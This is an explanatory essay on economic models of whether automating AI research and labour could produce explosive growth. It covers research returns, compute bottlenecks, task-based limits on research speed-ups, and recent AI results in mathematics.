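A single stock of technology hides the large differences between fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, therefore treat research on software, research on hardware and all other research separately. They find that growth becomes explosive if

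f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

Each f is an automation share, the fraction of people's tasks that AI performs. Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for research in the rest of the economy. Each kind of research has its own β.

The easiest way to read the condition is to imagine that effective computing power, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the hardware and the software, rises by 1 percent. That provides 1 percent more AI labour, which comes back as more effective computing power in four ways:

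- **Software, f_S/β_S.** Research effort on software rises by f_S percent, and software eventually becomes f_S/β_S percent better.
- **Hardware, f_H/β_H.** Chips improve in the same way, so each dollar buys more computing power.
- **Other research, f_A/((1−α)β_A).** The rest of the economy becomes more productive, and people spend part of the extra output on chips. Dividing by 1 − α adds the effect of the extra machines that higher productivity makes worth buying.
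- **Production, f_Y.** AI workers directly produce more goods and services, which also pay for more chips.

If the four add up to more than 1 percent, each round of the loop is bigger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues set β_S at 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1. With a labour share of two thirds, the condition becomes f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.48f_A > 1. The table shows how much AI would have to automate to meet this condition.

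| Where AI takes over tasks | Left side of the condition | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all research | 7.48f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | at the edge even with 100% |
| Other research only | 0.48f | not possible |

Thirteen percent is surprisingly little, and hardware accounts for two thirds of the total. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the share needed across the whole economy would rise to 29 percent. The low value of β_H is based on transistor density, which is a poor guide to what most users gain. Density is a more reasonable measure for running AI researchers, which depends on how many calculations a chip can do for its price.

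But thinking is only part of hardware research. Forethought starts from returns of about 5, the same as a β of 0.2, and assumes that human thought makes up 60 percent of the inputs. The rest includes laboratory equipment, which AI researchers would still need. This assumption lowers the returns to 3 and raises the threshold for hardware alone from 20 to 33 percent. Forethought then doubles the returns because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and cuts them to about 4 because the easiest improvements get used up. It lowers them further, by an unspecified amount, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. These are rough guesses, but Forethought still expects the returns to be well above 1.

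The thresholds also assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If it is lower, the tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks, although Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still explode if automation advances fast enough.

Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive when its percentage rate keeps rising, so an economy just past the threshold could spend many years at familiar growth rates before it reached 20 or 30 percent.

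### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, to see how soon growth might explode. In the simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

The 5 percent is essential because full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 to the condition, which on its own would make software improve at a constant exponential rate. Automating 5 percent of everything else adds 0.32, of which 0.25 comes from hardware. The total of 1.32 is enough for growth to keep accelerating.

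The six years start once software research is fully automated, so the simulation does not predict when the explosion would begin. The explosion also depends on returns to research staying high as software and chips improve by many orders of magnitude, but both would eventually approach physical limits. The useful result is that growth could accelerate within years rather than decades.

The simulation is fairly robust to errors in β_S. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, growth accelerates as long as the returns to software research are above about 0.68 (a β_S below about 1.5). Most central estimates of these returns are higher than that, but they are very uncertain.

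### How quickly software research gets harder

The usual way to estimate the returns to software research is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, this ratio equals λ/β. Tadepalli, for instance, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grow by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives returns of 1.07.

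Researchers have also studied chess, computer vision and language models. The chess estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Tadepalli compares it with estimates by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill. The last column shows the β_S that each central estimate implies if λ is 1.

| Field | Source | Returns (r) | Range | Implied β_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
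| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
| AI models in use | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |

A β_S of 1 is a sensible middle value, but four of the five ranges include both values at which growth would explode and values at which it would fizzle out. Forethought also lists returns of 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem-solving software, and estimates about a 50 percent chance that software research alone could sustain acceleration.

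More data would only partly help, because researchers do not know exactly what to count. Chess has some of the best records. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, received frequent updates between 2013 and 2024, and Erdil and colleagues could measure how much less computing power each version needed to play equally well. It is much less clear whose work produced those gains. Suppose efficiency grows by 20 percent a year, the number of people working on the best chess programs by 40 percent, and the number working on all game-playing programs by 10 percent. The returns are about 0.5 by the narrow count and 2 by the broad one.

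A more basic problem is that Erdil and colleagues often found no measure of research effort that explained progress significantly better than assuming effort made no difference. Effort may still matter, but when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, it is hard to tell from the data whether one caused the other.

The computing power available for experiments has also grown quickly. If bigger experiments caused some of the progress, dividing by the growth in staff overstates the researchers' contribution. Forethought cites a review by Eth and Davidson that allows for this and estimates a range of 0.5 to 2.

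Equal returns can lead to explosions of very different speeds. The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but the growth rate depends on A^(λ−β), so how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, which gives an r of 1.25 and a difference of 0.08. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.8 give the same r but a difference of 0.2. If the first doubling of software takes a year and AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the equation reaches infinity after about 18 years in the first case and 8 in the second.

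### Whether a fixed supply of chips would stop the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what happens if the number of chips stays fixed while better software supplies more and more AI researchers. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power for experiments:

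- If σ is above one, researchers can make up for a lack of experiments by designing and choosing them better. The condition is still λ > β.
- If σ is exactly one, it becomes (1−γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research. If γ is one half and λ is 1, β must be below 0.5 instead of below 1.
- If σ is below one, experiments eventually limit research however many researchers there are. Progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

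The third case practically rules out an explosion from software alone. If β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could already have caused one.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that it took up a growing share of their spending. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that computing power can easily replace researchers.

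But AI models also grew, so a test on a model close to the largest size took far more computing power than before. Each of these large experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

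The two estimates come from the same 27 observations but have opposite implications. Taking the size of models into account made a huge difference, which is one point in favour of the second estimate, because it should have made none if raw computing power were the right measure. But Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

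AI researchers might also find a way around the shortage. If they learned to predict the behaviour of large models from ever smaller experiments, they could run a growing number of useful tests on the same chips.

A lack of chips could stop the loop in another way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues of algorithms for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It found that these algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If new algorithms work well only with more computing power, a fixed number of chips would soon limit their benefits. Cunningham and colleagues also offer the more hopeful explanation that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips, and might find different ones if they knew the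 supply was fixed.

The supply of chips does not have to stay fixed. Better AI can lead to better chips and more money to buy them, which are the other loops in Davidson and colleagues' condition. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent if AI improves both software and chip technology, and at 90 percent if AI and robots also build the chips. These figures are judgments and do not account for any human decision to slow down. Making more chips takes longer than improving software, so a shortage could delay an explosion without preventing it.

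### What current data suggest

Most of these conditions apply once AI already does all the software research. Two papers from autumn 2026 examine whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do part of the work.

Tadepalli objects that the usual formula treats any researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading AI scientist. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do become bottlenecks, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

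Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The central estimates are 1.07 for the returns to efficiency and 3.45 for the returns to capability, and both must exceed 1. When Tadepalli accounts for the uncertainty in all the inputs, both exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations.

The 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and the model ignores the computing power needed for experiments and training. The results are more useful for deciding what to measure. Growth explodes in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest progress in efficiency, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. How quickly AI becomes cheaper to run seems to matter more than whether it can learn to do enough of the research.

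Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop as it works today. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1, meaning each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain in capability doubles research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

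The effect so far appears to be smaller. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points after February 2025, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were right, each point would have raised productivity by only about 9 percent. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

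That conclusion is sensitive to the returns to research. One estimate they cite has efficiency improving tenfold a year across the whole development process, instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent, below the 9 percent already observed. But research effort has probably grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

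Looking at one company may also understate the loop's strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If every improvement reaches the next model, this number equals λ/β. In practice, some gains are lost, for example because people cannot review all of the AI's work, but improvements also spread between companies. Suppose a 1 percent improvement at one of two similar companies leads to a further 0.7 percent at the same company and 0.4 percent at its rival. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

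Burtsev also shows why fast progress is weak evidence of an explosion. Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up research whether the reproduction number is 0.5 or 1.5. A loop that has just passed a reproduction number of 1 may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. As research gets harder near the limits of a method, the number can fall below 1 again, so an explosion may end long before AI reaches any physical limit.

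### Why the length of each round matters

All the singularities described so far come from equations in which improvements take effect immediately. In practice, each new model needs training and testing before it can help develop the next. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast the loop can speed up progress. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new generation takes a year, the effect of a small improvement cannot grow by more than about 50 percent a year, however much research takes place.

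Ord also argues that a singularity requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, a year has at most 12 rounds, and because each adds a finite amount, the total is finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a time, which is enough for an economic explosion.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which each round of research takes less time than the last. Suppose AI takes over the research behind Moore's Law, and chips first double in speed after two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. But new chips also need factories, and faster thinking would not shorten some steps in building them, such as waiting for concrete to set.

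Ord thinks it more plausible that progress will accelerate as AI takes over the research and each round gets shorter, but only until the rounds cannot get any shorter. Progress would then continue at a fast but constant exponential rate and level off when little is left to improve. The economy could grow explosively for years along this path without approaching a singularity.

A round of improvement takes much longer in some loops than in others. Ord estimates that improving the software tools around an AI model can take seconds and improving its training can take months, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Hardware contributes most to Davidson and colleagues' condition, but some of the most important hardware improvements may be the slowest to arrive.

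## Whether automating labour would be enough without new ideas

AI could raise growth even if it never discovered anything. AI that does research raises output by adding to knowledge, while AI that does bookkeeping, driving or building raises it by doing work that now needs a person. The first effect depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, and the second depends on what the AI costs, how many jobs it can do and how much of the extra output people reinvest. Supporters of the explosive growth argument often treat the two effects as one.

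### Machines that build more machines

In Solow's model, extra machines eventually add little because there are too few people to run them. Trammell and Korinek consider the opposite extreme, in which machines can do any job:

Y = AK + BL.

K is the number of machines and L the number of people. A is what one machine produces in a year, measured in machines, and B is what one person produces. Once machines produce almost everything, their number grows at

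growth rate = s·A − d,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the share of machines that wears out each year.

Suppose 100 robots each produce goods worth one robot a year, and their owners reinvest 30 percent of that output. The owners buy 30 new robots, 10 old ones wear out, and the next year there are 120. Growth continues at 20 percent a year even if the robots never improve, because investment can now add to the supply of labour. If engineers double what each robot produces, growth rises to 50 percent. Automating labour can therefore sustain a high, constant growth rate without new ideas, but the rate keeps rising only if knowledge keeps advancing.

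Growth depends heavily on the saving rate. If the owners reinvested only 15 percent, growth would fall from 20 percent to 5. People who expect to be rich soon might well save less. But automation also moves income from wages to the owners of capital, who currently save more. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) focuses on when the income from machines produces enough saving to pay for further automation.

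### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu put rough US numbers into a similar model with no technological progress. They assume an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, about 10^15 calculations a second on one estimate. At the chip prices of the time, such a worker would cost about $15,000. If society saved at least 20 percent of its output, as Western countries often have, the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year.

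In their model, growth is proportional to the saving rate and falls as AI workers become more expensive. If matching the brain took 10^16 calculations a second, which is also plausible, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and growth would be only 6 percent. The $15,000 figure also excludes robots. Industrial robots cost around $100,000, and giving one to every AI worker would reduce growth to about 7 percent, though much work doesn't require a robot. If chips and equipment lost 30 percent of their value each year, the saving rate would have to be 40 percent, which some countries, for instance in East Asia, have reached. Falling chip prices would raise growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected them to halve about every two and a half years.

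In the model, AI workers also have to produce with very little equipment. Growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers, which leaves each of them with about $6,400 worth of buildings, vehicles and tools, compared with about $424,000 for each American worker. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between workers and equipment, so a worker with 1.5 percent of today's equipment still produces 28 percent of today's output. But Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same calculation gives growth of about 11 percent instead of 30, which is still several times faster than today.

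### Automating production or research alone

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not (September 2025 revision of their review, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026).

If AI can do research but people must still produce the goods, the number of machines can grow only as fast as output. Returns to research are estimated at about one third for the whole US economy, which is too low for growth to sustain itself in this case. Automating research would raise long-run productivity growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, productivity would grow by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

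The transition could be much faster. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The chips' combined capacity has been doubling every ten months. The artificial researchers might also invent the machines that automate production.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a stronger case for AI as a worker in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They estimate that formal research accounts for only about 20 percent of the growth in US output per hour since 1988, and additional capital for about half. Unlike Jones, they do not count investment prompted by better technology as part of technology's contribution, so their figure for research probably understates how much ideas contribute. But they calculate that even if research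 caused all productivity growth, 1 percent more research spending would raise output by about 0.3 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for 1 percent more labour.

They also doubt that AI will automate science first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 main tasks. An AI that could do the other tasks, such as preparing tissue samples and running complex studies, could probably do most other jobs too.

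A newer model points the same way for the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15 percent a year without any advance in robotics. Faster innovation adds well under 1 percent to output per worker by then, so almost all the acceleration comes from automated work. Four years is a short time for discoveries to accumulate, and Korinek, Jones and colleagues also think they have probably underestimated innovation, because their model leaves out some of the ways in which research speeds up automation. They attach no probability to the scenario.

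### If doubling the machines does not double output

Samuel Hammond criticises the theory behind these forecasts in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). One of his main objections is that the robot economy balances on a "knife edge". Growth continues forever if doubling the machines doubles output, but it eventually fades if output rises by even slightly less.

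This is correct, but "eventually" can mean a very long time. Suppose knowledge is fixed, machines don't wear out, and 1 percent more machines, including AI workers, raises output by x percent. The table shows how many times larger the stock of machines can become before growth falls to half its initial rate.

| x | Increase in machines before growth halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | growth never slows |
| 0.95 | about 1 million-fold |
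| 0.9 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.8 | 32-fold |
| 0.7 | 10-fold |

An economy growing at 30 percent a year becomes about 14 times as large in a decade. Hammond's objection is therefore serious if x is 0.7 but not if it is 0.95.

The main reason to expect x to be below 1 is that people cannot make more land or more of some other natural resources. These receive less than 5 percent of income, so Trammell and Korinek use x = 0.95 as an example. Long-run economic growth is then 20 times productivity growth, so productivity growth of 1 percent a year would sustain economic growth of 20 percent a year. This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else. If resources are harder to replace than that, they stop growth sooner.

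Erdil and Besiroglu show that even modest progress in ideas can make up for a low x, because more machines can also do more research. If the returns to research are 0.32, a 1 percent increase in machines eventually raises productivity by 0.32 percent. Growth then accelerates if x plus 0.32 is more than 1, so x only has to exceed 0.68.

Hammond expects the 0.32 to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. He points out that a better way to make pizza does not help anyone make hamburgers. He also cites the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If Hammond is right, growth would not keep accelerating. But the result in the first row of the table requires no research, and the result in the second requires almost none, so his objection does not rule out a long burst of fast growth.

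Hammond illustrates diminishing returns with Qatar, where the supply of migrants is almost unlimited, so one more worker adds very little. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in these models the economy builds equipment and infrastructure along with the workers.

### GATE's growth paths

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 simulation, uses the worker argument to project economic growth. In the model, society invests in chips and in research on better chips and software. Some of the computing power trains AI models, and more training lets them do more tasks. The rest runs digital workers, whose output funds further investment. The model holds productivity outside AI constant, so it excludes any gains from AI curing diseases or inventing materials. Growth levels off at a high rate after full automation, as it does in the robot economy.

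Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. They then added three obstacles: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot change jobs. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and still became explosive around full automation.

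Fast growth at 30 percent automation is surprising, because the default elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.6. At that elasticity, unlimited AI labour on 30 percent of tasks, with people moving to the rest, would still multiply the combined output of all labour tasks by about 2.5. That is growth of 20 percent a year if spread over five years, but only 3 percent a year if spread over 30. The result therefore depends heavily on the pace of automation, which is very fast in the model.

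*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows in theory how growth can run away even if people and machines complement each other at any given level of automation. As data and capital accumulate, machines take over more tasks, and the tasks left to people matter less and less.

Epoch AI has serious doubts about GATE's numbers. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible". The run also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the investment only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho think the world may be investing too little, but admit that investors may know something the model leaves out.

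One such omission, which Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE*'s launch announcement, is the need for robots and other equipment. The model lets AI replace people in every task without them, even bricklaying. It also leaves out the time that businesses need to adopt new technology. Both omissions tend to raise its estimates of growth, while leaving out progress outside AI lowers them. Epoch AI says that the results are not its forecasts and recommends using the model only to study general patterns.

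### Whether people would want so much more

Without new ideas, growth means producing more of what already exists. If AI workers were extra people, doubling them could double output without making anyone richer. But AI workers do not consume, so people would have to want all the extra goods.

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth harder if AI does not also speed up research. They answer that most people still lack much of what money can already buy. Raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over, without any new inventions.

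Hammond replies that even the rich have only 24 hours a day to use what they buy. The comedian Jay Leno, for example, owns far more cars than he can drive. If the owners of AI reinvested everything in more machines, they would produce more than people wanted to buy, and profits would collapse. This is a good reason to expect growth to slow at very high incomes, but a weaker reason to doubt the first tenfold increase, since most people in the world are still poor by American standards. Those people would still need enough income to buy the goods.

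Hammond also notes that migrants from poor countries close 40 percent or more of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. He infers that technology and institutions make countries rich, not the number of workers or machines. AI workers in a badly run country might therefore produce much less. He expects growth to accelerate temporarily, perhaps dramatically, but finds it hard to imagine it ever staying at 30 percent.

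### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Epoch AI papers, and the economist Matt Clancy debated what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. They counted growth as explosive only if it lasted at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, though he ended by calling anything between 25 and 75 percent reasonable. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

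Clancy's main evidence is that machines have been taking over human work for a century without speeding up growth. He explains this with a simple model in which machines take over 1 percent of the tasks needed for innovation each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. But innovation also gets harder each year, so each task takes 1 percent more hours. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 percent. For growth to speed up, automation would have to become much faster or cover every task.

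Besiroglu agrees, and expects AI to do one or the other. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and companies had to reorganise their work around them. An AI that could do anything a person can would take over many tasks at once, and companies could add more of it by buying computing power. Clancy points out that the computing power used to train AI had already grown 100-million-fold in a decade without visibly affecting economic growth. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as missing robots, scarce materials and licensing rules, to keep automation slow even if none of them could stop it alone.

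The disagreement is largely about speed. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 100. The economy would grow by about 26 percent a year if that took 20 years, but by less than 5 percent if it took a century. A century of steady growth is good evidence about gradual automation, but weaker evidence about an AI that can learn almost any job. Clancy's low estimate is therefore most convincing if AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did.

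### How much survives if knowledge grows slowly

Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and think it "very unlikely" that disappointing research would by itself prevent explosive growth. The second judgment seems too confident. Without much new knowledge, growth could still be explosive for a decade or more if AI workers were cheap, needed little equipment and could do physical work, but it would not keep accelerating towards a singularity. With less favourable but realistic assumptions about costs and equipment, their own model gives growth of 6 to 11 percent.

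The argument that automating labour would be enough still depends on some new ideas. Someone has to invent capable robots, and chips may have to become much cheaper. GATE holds other technology fixed but lets chips and AI software keep improving, so growth in that model also depends on research. Still, the argument requires much less than an endless supply of discoveries across the whole economy.

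Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines able to do all work can be built at any price, however high, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. How soon depends on how fast knowledge grows, because better technology raises wages. A machine that costs ten times too much today would become worth buying in about 116 years if wages grew by 2 percent a year, or in about 230 years if they grew by 1 percent.

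## Which parts of research AI speeds up

A drug researcher reads papers, forms a hypothesis, grows cells, runs instruments, analyses results and decides what to try next. AI might do some of these tasks almost instantly and others not at all. The idea production function treats research effort as a single quantity, so it cannot show the effect of speeding up only some tasks.

### Research as a set of tasks

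Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that divides a fixed budget among many tasks. People can do all the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. The team uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar than a person. The rate of progress depends on how many tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks.

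Jones writes the elasticity in terms of a parameter θ, where σ = 1/(1 − θ). His main case, θ = −1, is a σ of 0.5, the value at which a perfect oven could only double the bakery's output. If some tasks become free and instant while the others stay the same, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

(1/u)^(1/(1−σ)),

where u is the share of the original budget that went to the tasks that did not improve. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 2.

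Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, and equipment, materials and buildings make up the rest. Suppose a team spends $2 million on people and $1 million on machines, and the machines become infinitely good. The team can then move the $1 million to the human tasks and get 1.5 times as much of them done. The machine tasks also caused a third of the delay, and removing that delay speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, so the team makes progress 2.25 times as fast overall.

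That speedup is small even for infinitely intelligent AI, and it is still an overestimate. Much of the machine budget goes to things like electricity, laboratories and particle accelerators, which software cannot replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, progress becomes at most 1.44 times as fast.

AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks that people do now. In the table, σ is 0.5 and AI is infinitely good at every task it takes over. The middle column gives Jones's limits if all the other machines become infinitely good too. The last column gives the limits from the same formula if equipment and materials stay as they are.

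| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up if all machines become infinitely good | Maximum speed-up if equipment stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 6.25 |
| 100% | no limit | 9 |

The columns differ so much because the figure of 225 requires perfect microscopes and free electricity as well as superhuman AI. If equipment and materials still cost as much per experiment as they do today, even AI that did all the human work for free would make research only nine times as fast.

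Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. Even on his more generous assumptions, that speedup is impossible until AI takes over about half of human research tasks. Past that point, machines have to become about 100 times as productive if people keep 40 percent of their present tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if people keep 20 percent.

Productivity gains on that scale are plausible for AI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by at least three-quarters each year. At that pace, AI would do 100 times as much per dollar in a little over three years. But if people still had to do more than half of their present tasks, research would be less than ten times as fast as it is today.

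Jones applies this to Amodei's country of geniuses. With σ at 0.5, millions of geniuses cannot speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks have to happen outside a computer. Amodei's geniuses could direct laboratory equipment and human assistants, so they might take over more than half of those tasks, depending on how much of laboratory work is really thinking.

These speed-ups are also only the initial effect, because the growth rate of the whole economy falls back as ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, a permanent tenfold speed-up eventually makes productivity about 2.1 times what it would otherwise have been, and a 225-fold speed-up makes it about 5.7 times as high. For growth to explode, AI would have to keep improving, or the extra output would have to pay for more and more research.

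Even a much smaller acceleration would matter. Jones calculates that if productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8, people would be about 50 times as well off after 150 years as they were at the start.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these limits depend on σ. In Jones's other main case, θ is −0.5 and σ is two thirds, so the exponent in the formula is 3 instead of 2. AI then needs to take over only about 30 percent of human tasks to make a tenfold speed-up possible. With 90 percent automation and unchanged equipment, the maximum is about 16 instead of 6.25. If σ were one or more, there would be no maximum.

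Jones's best evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that θ was below zero in all of them, typically about −1. However, they estimated θ from differences between researchers, not between machines. A slow experiment may not hold back a fast computer to the same degree that a weak colleague holds back a strong one.

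Jones also draws on Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. This corresponds to a σ of 0.5. The law applies to a program whose parts run one after another, but scientists can often skip an experiment if they can predict its result through better analysis.

Jones's historical examples are more intuitive. He estimates that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute, but economists have not started making discoveries millions of times as fast. Telescopes and microscopes also far surpass the human eye, and Jones thinks AlphaFold did little by itself to speed up drug design.

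This evidence shows that other tasks matter, but it is less informative about σ. A lifetime is roughly 40 million minutes. If such calculations made up 5 percent of research spending, speeding them up by that factor would make economists progress only about 2.4 times as fast, even with a σ of one. Nobody measures progress in economics well enough to rule that out.

The evidence from AI companies is no clearer. Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power for experiments, 2.58 and about zero. A σ of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for most of science, but the maximum speed-ups it implies are much less certain than they look.

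### Mathematics and software

Jones expects AI to have its greatest effect in fields where thinking is nearly the whole job, such as pure mathematics and software design. Mathematicians do not have to wait for cells to grow, and they need little equipment besides computers.

AI has improved at mathematics very quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in the first half of 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians said an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months of work.

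A year later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. The model constructed sets of points for which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε) for some such ε. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found "exciting in itself".

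A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July. The conjecture is about functions that take several numbers and return just as many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a function never sends two nearby points to the same place, then it never sends two distant points to the same place either, and another function of the same kind can reverse it.

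In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) describes a function of three variables, found with Anthropic's Fable model, that sends three different points to the same place. Anyone can check this in a few lines of arithmetic. Finding the function was far harder, because more than 1,300 terms of a related formula had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it very unlikely that anyone could have found it by brute force. Mathematicians have since worked out a geometric explanation, and the conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

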